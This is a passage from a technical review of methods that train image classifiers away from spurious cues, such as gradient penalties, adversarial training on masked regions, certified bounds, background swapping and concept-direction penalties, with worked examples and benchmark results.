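The product can be zero even when the model relies on the cue. In the two-feature logistic model from the previous section, the influence term for the cue at the input (1, 1) is $I=(1-p)(2pw_2-1)$. With weights (1, 0.6), $p$ is 0.832 and the positive and negative terms in the second bracket nearly cancel. The penalty is then close to zero, although the model's probability for the right answer falls to 0.60 when the cue points the wrong way. Exact cancellation is less likely in a large network, but the factor $1-p$ also shrinks the penalty as the model becomes confident.

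Shao and colleagues allow mask entries of −1 to favour a feature, but the published formula squares each entry, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

They tested the method on photographs of horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition dataset in which the source tag in the corner of some pictures had become a cue for "horse". The first row of results gives accuracy after they randomized the tag area, and the second gives accuracy after they randomized everything else:

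| | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag area randomized | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Everything else randomized | 74% | 65% | 76% |

Shao and colleagues count this as a success because 84% is higher than 76%. But a model that ignored the tag area should be near 50% in the second row, and the influence penalty left it slightly higher than ordinary training did. The input-gradient penalty looks better on that measure. (On the plant images, the equivalent figure did fall to 51%.)

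The method needs a differentiable model and takes longer to train than the input-gradient penalty. Shao and colleagues reported 9 minutes against 7 on Decoy MNIST, but Friedrich and colleagues measured a larger gap, 1,009 seconds against 492. The right penalty weight is also hard to guess. Shao and colleagues used 0.001 on Decoy MNIST and 10 million on the photographs, while Friedrich and colleagues needed 100,000 for their own Decoy MNIST network.

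### Rewarding attribution in the right place

Annotators can also mark what a model *should* use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did this for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Such models often ignore the image. For example, they answer "yellow" when asked what colour the bananas are, even when the bananas are unripe.

The human data came from people who saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The model divides the image into candidate regions. HINT gives each region a human score, based on how much of the sharpening fell inside it compared with outside. The model's own score for region $r$ is the summed gradient of the correct answer's output $o$ with respect to the region's features $P^r$:

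$$\alpha^r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

Human scores run from 0 to 1 and gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the rankings. It finds the set $\mathcal S$ of region pairs that the model and the humans rank in opposite orders, and minimizes

$$\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\big|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\big|+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss. Ranking means that no one has to choose a target size for the gradients. Like the other gradient methods, HINT requires differentiating twice.

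Selvaraju and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the model's attention weights to match the human maps. This did little to reduce the bias, because later layers can still produce answers without using the attended features. With human maps for 6% of the training data, HINT raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, to 46.7%, on a test set where the usual answers differ from those in training. But later control experiments produced similar gains with irrelevant regions, so the human maps may not explain the improvement.

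Bounding boxes are cheaper to draw than exact outlines, but they include some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, propose a loss that tolerates this. Their mask $M$ is 1 *inside* the box, the reverse of $A$. With $a_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$ and $a_i^+$ for its positive part, the energy loss is

$$-\frac{\sum_i M_i\,a_i^+}{\sum_i a_i^+}$$

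The penalty is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, so it does not depend on how that attribution is spread there.

### Four cells, four scores

Take an image with four cells. The box covers two of them, one with a bird and one with background, and the other two lie outside. After dividing the map by its largest absolute value to get $\hat a$, three other losses are possible:

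- The outside penalty, $\sum_i(1-M_i)\hat a_i^2$, is the 2017 penalty applied to any attribution.
- The uniform loss, $\frac14\sum_i|M_i-\hat a_i^+|$, asks for 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 outside.
- The inside-only loss, $-\frac12\sum_i M_i\log\hat a_i^+$, asks for 1 everywhere inside and ignores the rest.

The table lists attributions in the order bird, background in the box, and the two outside cells. Lower scores are better.

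| Attribution map | Outside penalty | Uniform | Inside-only | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | ∞ | −1 |
| Whole box: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bird and outside: 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | ∞ | −0.67 |
| Whole box and outside: 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Bird, with outside evidence against: 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | ∞ | −1 |

The uniform loss is lower for the fourth map than for the first, even though the fourth has attribution on the background outside the box and the first has attribution only on the bird. The inside-only loss ranks them in the same wrong order and gives the fourth map a perfect score. The energy loss and the outside penalty both rank the first map above the fourth. They differ on the third and fourth maps, where the extra attribution inside the box lowers the energy loss but not the outside penalty.

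In the last row, the outside cell counts against the predicted class, as a land background might count against "waterbird". The energy loss uses only positive attributions, so it scores this map as perfect, while the outside penalty gives it the worst score in the column.

### Comparing losses, attributions and networks

Rao and colleagues compared these four losses on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs. They used a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and two variants of it. One variant, an X-DNN, allows integrated gradients to be computed in a single backward pass. The other, a B-cos network, is built so that its own weights yield an attribution for each input. They applied the losses at the input, at the last convolutional layer and, for the B-cos network, at three layers in between. To reduce computation, they used the attribution for only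 one randomly chosen class per image in each batch.

The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the boxes, on both datasets and for all three networks. On VOC, the same held for B-cos versions of two other architectures, one of them a transformer. The uniform loss did best on a different score, which measures how well the highlighted area overlaps the whole box. Each loss nearly optimizes the score on which it did best, so neither result is surprising. The scores are also computed from the attribution that training adjusted, so they don't show that what the models rely on changed.

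The choice of network mattered considerably when the penalty was applied at the input. With the energy loss on VOC, the B-cos network had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes and a classification score (F1, which combines precision and recall) of 79.4%. The best figures were 62.3% and 68.9% for the X-DNN, and 55.8% and 69.0% for the standard network. When the penalty was applied at the last layer, localization improved for every network. Applying it at a middle layer of a B-cos network sharpened the input attributions almost as well as applying it at the input, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

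Some models improved in both localization and accuracy. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points of attribution inside the boxes and 1.4 points of F1. Usually, though, accuracy fell somewhat as localization improved, as we'd expect when the test images contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training images.

Reliance itself was at stake in a test on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, with boxes for a random 1% of the training images. Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the model had to classify the background and the bird became the cue:

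| B-cos network | Birds: worst group | Birds: overall | Backgrounds: worst group | Backgrounds: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Uniform loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The energy loss helped in both directions, so the boxes steered the model. But with two classes, 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing, and the model clearly still used the background a lot.

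### Forbidding wrong reasons and rewarding right ones

Irrelevant features are usually easier to identify than relevant ones. Anyone can see that a coloured patch is irrelevant to cancer, but saying which part of a lesion matters takes expertise. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the relevant part of an image is also typically much smaller than the irrelevant part.

However, penalizing the use of one irrelevant feature doesn't prevent a model from relying on others. Suppose the logistic model has a core feature and two cues, all equal to the label in training, and the annotator marks only the first cue. Weights of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) then have the same cross-entropy and the same penalty of zero, so the training loss doesn't favor the core feature over the second cue. Rieger and colleagues saw something similar on the ISIC images. The network they penalized for using patches still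 used rulers, which appear in roughly 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the others.

Rewarding the right reason has the opposite gap, because the model can still rely on irrelevant features. A ranking loss that requires only that the core feature matter most is fully satisfied by weights of 1.2 on the core feature, 0.8 on the first cue and 0 on the second. When the first cue points the wrong way, that model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.88 for a model with weights of (2, 0, 0). The gap is wider in visual question answering, because the shortcut is in the wording of the question and HINT ranks only regions of the image.

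Friedrich and colleagues tested a reward on pictures of clothing with Decoy MNIST's grey swatches added. It scored 58.2%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 89.4% for the input-gradient penalty. They call the reward HINT, but it minimizes the squared difference between a normalized Grad-CAM map and the mask, which makes it closer to the uniform loss than to the original HINT's ranking loss. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about ranking losses.

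An obvious remedy is to use both kinds of feedback, which Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* by adding the losses. Combining the input-gradient penalty with the same reward again gave 89.4% on the clothing images. On Decoy MNIST, the combination scored 94.4%, below the 98.8% of the penalty alone.

They also combined penalties on different kinds of attribution. On Decoy MNIST, with only the input-gradient penalty, input gradients highlighted none of the swatch area, but Grad-CAM still highlighted 13.3% of it. Adding a Grad-CAM penalty reduced that to 3.1%, while accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.1%.

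## Requiring the output to stay the same when marked features change

Most of the penalties described so far measure attributions at the training examples themselves. An attribution of zero there does not mean that the output would stay the same if the feature changed. Suppose a cue $x$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the model's raw score is

$$g(x)=\frac{3x-x^3}{2},\qquad g'(x)=\frac{3(1-x^2)}{2}.$$

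The slope is zero at both +1 and −1, so an input-gradient penalty is zero on every training example. But $g(1)=1$ and $g(-1)=-1$, so the score equals the cue. All of the change happens between the two values, where the slope reaches 1.5 and there are no training examples to penalize.

A neural network can do much the same with two rectified linear units:

$$h(x)=\max(0,\,2x+1)-\max(0,\,2x-1)-1$$

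This function is −1 for every $x$ below −0.5 and +1 for every $x$ above 0.5, and it rises steeply in between. A linear model can't behave like this, because its slope is the same everywhere. That is why the guarantee Fel and colleagues proved for linear models doesn't carry over to networks.

Strong weight decay closes the loophole. The score has to rise by 2 over a distance of 2, and a sudden rise needs large weights. If weight decay keeps the weights small, the rise spreads out until the slope is well above zero at the training examples too, where the gradient penalty acts on it. Heo and colleagues demonstrated this with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data in which the vertical coordinate was the cue. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so predictions still depended on the cue. Strong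 weight decay straightened the boundary. However, strong weight decay also makes the model less sensitive to the core feature, as already seen on the ISIC images.

### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues propose treating the mask as a set of permitted changes. If a feature is irrelevant, the model should give the right answer whatever value that feature takes. Training minimizes

$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot A_n),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

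where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\epsilon$ is a change to the input. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only features with a 1 in the mask $A_n$ change, each by at most $\kappa$. The maximum picks out the permitted change that does the most damage, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The objective contains no attribution, so training doesn't have to differentiate twice.

The choice of $\kappa$ matters a great deal. With $\kappa=0.4$, a cue of +1 can range from 0.6 to 1.4. The function $h$ is 1 throughout that range, so a model that relies entirely on the cue pays nothing extra. Once $\kappa$ exceeds 1, the ranges around +1 and −1 overlap. A cue value of 0 is then possible for both classes, and no function of the cue alone can be right for both. So the permitted change has to be more than half the distance between the cue's values. The results that Heo and colleagues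 report on Decoy MNIST fit this account: worst-group accuracy was 13.6% with a limit of 0.1, 40.1% with a limit of 1 and 51.4% with a limit of 3. (It fell back to 42.6% at 5, so larger isn't always better.)

Finding the most damaging change exactly is impractical for a network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations. The crudest adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies of each example.

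The second is projected gradient descent, a standard way of constructing adversarial examples. It computes how the loss depends on each marked feature, moves each one in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any that exceed the limit. Heo and colleagues repeat these steps seven times per example. The search can get stuck and miss the change that raises the loss most.

The third approximation, interval bound propagation, avoids searching. It replaces each marked feature with the interval of values it could take and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. Training then uses the lower end of the interval for the correct class's score and the upper ends for the other classes' scores. The resulting loss can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

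The overestimate can be large. For $h$ at $x=1$ with $\kappa=1$, the cue ranges from 0 to 2. The first unit's output lies between 1 and 5 and the second's between 0 and 3, which puts the score between $1-3-1=-3$ and $5-0-1=4$. Its true range is 0 to 1. The calculation treats the two units as if they could vary independently, but both depend on the same $x$. These errors build up through the layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. The method is relatively fast, however. In their timings, training took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 for the gradient penalty and 4.9 for projected gradient descent.

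### Two theorems about smoothness

Heo and colleagues support the argument about weight decay with two theorems about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly the functions vary, and a long length scale makes them very smooth.

In the first theorem, the gradient with respect to the cue is assumed to be zero at every training point. Even then, changing the cue changes the output by at least an amount proportional to the size of the change. The constant of proportionality is small only if the length scale is long, so zero gradients at the training points make the model insensitive to the cue everywhere only if the function is already very smooth.

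The second theorem, which covers training on altered inputs, puts an upper limit on how much the output can change when the cue changes. This limit, too, depends on smoothness, but it also depends on coverage, which is the largest gap between any value the cue could take and the nearest value at which training has made the loss small. A better search for damaging changes shrinks this gap, so the model can ignore the cue without being smooth in every direction.

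The theoretical case for neural networks is weaker. For a two-layer network with zero gradients on the marked features, Heo and colleagues prove that the output drifts little when the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces, is small. They don't prove that large weights must cause drift, so the toy experiment is better evidence on that point.

### Many redundant cues

Training on altered inputs has a weakness of its own, which appears when many features carry the same cue. Every pixel of a grey swatch reveals the digit, for instance. Heo and colleagues work out a simple case in which a linear model predicts a number $y$. There are $D$ irrelevant features, all exactly equal to $y$, and one core feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features. The fitted weights are

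$$w_{\text{each cue}}=\frac{1}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $D=100$ and $K=10$, the core feature gets a weight of 0.09 and the cues together get 0.91. If all the cues changed sign, the prediction would too. With a single cue, the core feature gets 0.91 and the cue gets 0.09.

This happens because independent noise averages out. The mean of 100 noisy cues has a variance of only 0.01, while the core feature has a variance of 0.1, so the cues still predict better. A search that found the true worst case would avoid this problem by moving all 100 cues in the same direction at once. Heo and colleagues argue that approximate searches in deep networks fall short in a similar way when there are many marked features.

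On their version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, projected gradient descent and the gradient penalty each got about half of the worst class right, but training with both losses added together got nearly all of it right:

| Training method | Decoy MNIST: worst group | Plants: worst group | Salient ImageNet: accuracy | Salient ImageNet: core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
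| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | – | – |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | – | – |
| Projected gradient descent and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 94.6% | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | – | – |

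The gradients of the trained networks suggest that the combination works so well because the gradient penalty makes the gradient on the decoy half small in absolute terms, while interval bounds make it small relative to the gradient on the digit half. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit half, because the penalty had suppressed both. With interval bounds alone, the gradient on the decoy half was 6.7, which was only 5% of the gradient on the digit half. That network relied mainly on the digit but still used the decoy.

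Other combinations helped less. Adding projected gradient descent to a penalty on integrated gradients gave 62.1%, and adding it to a penalty on contextual decomposition gave 64.2%. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps gave 8.1%, no better than ordinary training, while projected gradient descent gave 37.4% and the two together gave 39.4%.

### Plants and photographs

Heo and colleagues had no test set of plant images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of each test image with a constant colour. Even adding random noise during training raised worst-group accuracy on this test by about 10 percentage points. They suggest that the background cues are fine-grained patterns that a little noise destroys.

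A second test, with noise in the background, bears more directly on whether a local penalty has global effects. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Noise level in the background | 1 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| Projected gradient descent and gradient penalty | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

With mild noise, the gradient penalty did almost as well as the combination. It fell further behind as the noise grew, which we'd expect if it protects the model only near the training images.

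The photographs came from six classes of Salient ImageNet, and the network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Relative core sensitivity, the last column of the earlier table, is the accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region minus the accuracy with noise everywhere except the spurious region, rescaled so that the best possible score is 100. The combined method did best on this measure too. Noise on the spurious regions lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.9 points and the combined method's by 0.8. However, training on small changes to the marked pixels prepares a network for exactly this test, and the scores don't measure how the networks would do if an object appeared in a completely different setting.

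### Bounding the gradient throughout a region

The method that Ghitu and colleagues call R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a whole region around each example:

$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|A_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n+A_n\odot\xi)\big\|_2\Big]$$

The change $\xi$ again affects only the marked features, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the region. For $g$ at $x=1$, a radius of 1 includes $x=0$, so the penalty is based on a slope of 1.5 instead of zero. Changing the function's shape doesn't remove the problem, because any score that goes from −1 to +1 over a distance of 2 must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. But the region must be wide enough to include that place. For $h$, which is flat above 0.5, a radius of 0.4 at $x=1$ would give a penalty of zero.

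If the gradient on the marked features is at most $\delta$ throughout the region, changing those features by an amount $r$ within it can move the output by at most $\delta r$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, $\delta r(1+r/2)$, by assuming that a bound on the gradient also bounds how fast the gradient changes. That assumption is false in general. For example, the function $\sin(100x)/100$ has a slope that never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The argument for the method still holds, because the simpler limit doesn't need this assumption.

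They also argue that R4 handles many redundant cues better. In a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, their bound on the size of the irrelevant weights grows with $\sqrt{k}$ under output-based training but doesn't grow under R4. However, they derive the $\sqrt{k}$ by changing one feature at a time, and the factor disappears if all the features change together, as the objective allows. Any advantage of R4 is therefore more likely to come from how well training approximates the maximum than from the objective itself.

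The three variants of R4 parallel the three approximations above:

- The random variant samples several changes to the marked features and keeps the one with the largest effect on the gradient. Each sample needs one forward and one backward pass.
- The adversarial variant searches for such a change by projected gradient descent, at two forward and two backward passes per step.
- The certified variant carries intervals through the forward pass and then the backward pass, which gives a range that is certain to contain the gradient. By their count this takes two forward and two backward passes in total.

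The published formulas for all three variants measure how much the gradient *changes* from its value at the training example. For a linear model that change is always zero, however heavily the model relies on the cue. So the variants also need the 2017 penalty at the example itself, and Ghitu and colleagues describe R4 as minimizing both quantities.

For $h$ at $x=1$ with a radius of 1, certification bounds the slope between 0 and 2. The first unit is active throughout and contributes a slope of 2. The second is active for only some values of the cue, so it subtracts between 0 and 2. The upper bound is exact here.

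Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on an easier version of Decoy MNIST, with swatches in the corners:

| Training method | Decoy MNIST: worst group | Plants: worst group (± standard deviation) | Salient ImageNet: core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 52.5% ± 10.0 | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% ± 20.6 | 51.6 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% ± 5.1 | – |
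| R4, random | 88.9% | 66.5% ± 29.2 | 62.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5% | 79.2% ± 5.7 | 68.5 |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 82.3% ± 1.1 | – |

On Decoy MNIST, the certified variant gets about 5% of the worst class wrong, compared with 15% for the plain penalty. The plant results vary so much between runs that most of the ranking is unreliable, although the certified variant did best and varied least. On Salient ImageNet, the adversarial variant kept the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training, whereas the plain penalty lowered it to 95.5%. The random variant did best on the ISIC skin images, so no single variant is best on every dataset.

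Further tests support the argument about smoothness. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but hardly depended on how many images had masks. Much of their accuracy therefore seems to have come from weight decay. The certified variant reached its score without any. Ghitu and colleagues also measured how widely the gradient could vary around each example. For the certified variant, the average range was 0.9 on the swatch and 39 on the rest of the image. For the plain penalty it was 4.4 and 7.7, so that penalty had flattened the network's response to the digit almost as much as its response to the swatch. On the plants, the certified variant's figures were 89 and 98, so it barely distinguished leaf from background, perhaps because the masks cover so much of each image.

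### What a certificate guarantees

Interval methods can certify individual predictions. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no change to the marked features within the limit can alter the prediction. A certified bound on the gradient works similarly, by limiting how far the output can move. Random sampling and projected gradient descent can't certify a prediction, because both may miss a change that alters it.

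The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen limit, and removing a real cue may exceed that limit. Ghitu and colleagues mention reliance on unknown spurious features as a reason to want certificates, but a certificate can't address a cue that nobody marked. Certifying a new image also requires a mask for that image. A certificate doesn't show that the model uses the core feature, since a model that gives every input the same answer would pass perfectly. Training against a bound also doesn't guarantee that the final bound will be tight enough to be useful, and the range of 89 on the plants is probably too wide.

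Certification has also been limited to small networks. Ghitu and colleagues used one hidden layer for Decoy MNIST, and four convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones for the plants. Adding or removing layers sharply lowered the certified variant's accuracy. They did not use interval methods in their experiments with ResNet-18 or with BERT, an early transformer language model much smaller than current ones. They tested the random and adversarial variants on both models, including a test on film reviews.

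### Replacing the marked region

Another option is to remove or replace the marked region, which avoids having to choose a radius. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared this approach with attribution penalties. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and used one of three cues to the label: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random at test time. The models were a ResNet-18 and a larger vision transformer.

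Extra training on copies that showed only the clothing raised test accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Penalties on attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points, though they improved the look of the explanations more. The difference was clearest for the squares and for backgrounds that closely matched the label. Gains were smaller and less reliable with the colour cast, which stays on the clothing when the background is cut out. Combining all the losses didn't consistently help, unlike in Heo and colleagues' results, but Dembinsky and colleagues hadn't tuned the combination as a whole. They also chose each penalty weight by its accuracy on images with random cues. A practitioner may not have such images, so all of these gains are somewhat optimistic.

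Cutting out the background produces images unlike those the model will be used on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) makes more realistic changes by swapping backgrounds between images. Roder and Schweighofer train a small network on a few hundred hand-labelled images to separate foreground from background. An image generator then fills the hole where each object was. During training, they paste each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds and keep its label. Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because they avoid having to choose what to put in place of altered features. That choice is now a minor obstacle, at least for backgrounds, since Roder and Schweighofer found that even scrambled pixels often worked nearly as well as a generated fill.

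One test used Waterbirds with the exceptions removed from the training set, so that all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. An earlier method that also uses masks to alter images reached 79.1%, and background swapping scored 13.1 points higher than that. Waterbirds is a favourable test because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds, so the swapped training images closely resemble the test images. Background swapping also works only when the cue can be cut away from the object, so it can't address a colour cast or a cue on the object itself.

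## Constraining concepts inside the network

Annotation masks mark locations, but cues such as colour, brightness, texture and photographic style can extend over the whole image, including the object. In a two-pixel image, for example, the shape might be the difference between the pixels, $x_1-x_2$, and the brightness their sum, $x_1+x_2$. An annotator who wants to rule out brightness has to mark both pixels. The penalty, which is the sum of squared gradients over the marked pixels, is then 2 both for a linear model that uses only the shape (weights 1 and −1) and for one that uses only the brightness (weights 1 and 1). It can't favour the shape because both concepts use the same pixels.

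Penalizing the squared slope of the score along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the direction in which brightness changes, favours the shape model, because the squared slope is 0 for that model and 2 for the brightness model. Most concepts don't correspond to one fixed direction in pixel space, so the methods in this section constrain what a network computes from the pixels.

Heatmaps have the same limitation as masks. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label. It classified every training image correctly, but only 23% of test images with other colours. For a 0 that the network misclassified as a 9, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit, which is the region a user would want the model to rely on, so the user had nothing to correct in the heatmap.

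Even a cue with a clear location in the image doesn't stay in that location inside the network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a classifier on pairs of images with and without a cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but not in later ones, where other parts of the representation carried the cue's influence. The median point at which the replacement stopped working was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. This spread is a problem for any penalty that applies a mask to a late layer, as Grad-CAM penalties do.

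### Rules about objects and their attributes

Stammer and colleagues moved the constraint from pixels to a table of symbols. One part of their model divides a picture into objects and lists each object's size, shape, material, colour and position in the table. The other part classifies the picture from this table alone. Integrated gradients give each table entry an attribution, and the annotation mask has the shape of the table instead of the image. The mask encodes the rule "never base the decision on grey" as a 1 in the grey column for every object in every picture.

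They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training. Scenes in class 2 contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. Class 3 has no planted cue. In the test set, the cube's colour and the sphere's material vary at random.

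| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, masks over the relevant objects | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Symbolic model, true class rules | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| Symbolic model, "never grey" | 81.7% | 83.3% |

Masks barely helped the convolutional network, because the grey cube is the right object to look at whatever its colour. The 91.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated user supplied the true rule for each class, which is close to supplying the answer. The more realistic correction "never grey" raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%. But the average over all three classes rose by only 1.6 points, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from about 96% to about 83% on average. Stammer and colleagues call the overall gain minor and don't discuss that loss.

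This approach requires a table with the right columns. Stammer and colleagues pretrained the first part of their model on scenes with labelled attributes, which are easy to generate for coloured blocks but hard to obtain for photographs. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) applies the same kind of correction to concepts the network has learned, using feedback that marks which ones the classifier must not use.

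### Penalizing a direction in activation space

An ordinary network has no such table, but its activations at a given layer form a vector $z$, and a concept often corresponds roughly to a direction $v$ in that space. Adding the concept to an image moves $z$ along $v$. If $s(z)$ is the score that the remaining layers compute from $z$, a penalty on the concept is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\nabla_z s(z))^2\big],$$

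the squared slope of the score along the concept's direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced this penalty as RR-ClArC, an extension of an earlier method that edited activations directly. The user only has to say which images contain the cue, not where it is.

They fine-tuned networks on four datasets with different cues. For the hand X-rays they brightened images of one class, and for the skin lesions they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which is hardly visible. Neither cue has a location, so the masks for the input-gradient penalty covered the whole image. The table gives the accuracy of one convolutional network, VGG-16, on test images that contain the cue:

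| | Hand X-rays: brightness | Skin lesions: hidden message | ImageNet: timestamp | Hair colour: collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Concept penalty | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

On the brightened X-rays, the input-gradient penalty did not help, while the concept penalty brought the network almost back to the 78.8% it scored on unaltered images. On the collars, which an annotator can outline, the two penalties did almost equally well. The concept penalty lowered VGG-16's accuracy on images without the cue by at most two points, but other networks lost more. An EfficientNet fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on clean skin images, probably because the penalized direction also carried useful information.

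The penalty can be restricted to a single class. The network had learned to use the timestamp as a cue for the tench, a fish, but networks also need features of that kind to recognize digital clocks. When Dreyer and colleagues penalized only the tench score, accuracy on the related classes did not drop. Training took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 73% longer for the input-gradient penalty, because the extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer.

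### A good detector can give the wrong direction

The usual way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear classifier to detect the concept from activations and use its weights. But these weights can differ substantially from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, $z=(t+n,\;n)$, where $t$ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated variation. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover $t$, so its weights point along (1, −1). Adding the concept changes only $t$, however, so it moves the activation along (1, 0).

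If we penalize the detector's direction, a score with weights (1, 1) has zero penalty even though it equals $t+2n$, which still depends on the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (2, 0), because $n$ averages out. Penalizing that direction instead forces the weight on the first coordinate to zero, so the score no longer depends on the concept.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared classifier directions with the difference of means on skin images with a timestamp as the cue. In VGG-16, 62% of the attribution fell on the timestamp before correction. Correcting with classifier directions left at least 54% there, and correcting with the difference of means left 26%. The difference of means isn't always the better choice. In a ResNet-18, it gave the highest accuracy on images with timestamps (73%, against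 at most 60% for the classifiers), but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. In the same network, three of the four classifier directions did better than the difference of means on the brightened X-rays.

Detection accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a direction represents the right concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that even directions trained on no examples of the target concept detected it almost as well as ordinary classifiers did, by using whatever tends to appear alongside it. A classifier for "car" responded to vegetation and stretches of road. So a penalty meant to stop a model from using a spurious cue can be based on a direction that also relies on a spurious cue.

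### Waterbirds with no exceptions

Fel and colleagues tested direction penalties on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images. The test set contained 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Methods that give more weight to exceptions can't work here, because no training image breaks the link between bird type and background.

The absence of exceptions also makes the direction harder to find. In the training set, the difference between the average water image and the average land image is also the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Penalizing it would suppress the bird along with the background. Fel and colleagues therefore used 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, and averaged the change in activation:

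$$\delta=\mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{water}}-z_{\text{land}}\big],\qquad v=\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

The bird is the same in both images of a pair, so what remains is mostly the effect of the background. This took 128 images and no labels for the birds.

Training minimizes the task loss plus $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(z,v)^2]$, where $\nu$ measures how much the score relies on the concept. They tried seven measures, including these three:

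- The gradient, $v\cdot\nabla s(z)$, is the slope used by Dreyer and colleagues.
- Gradient times input, $(v\cdot\nabla s(z))(v\cdot z)$, multiplies that slope by the amount of the concept in the activation.
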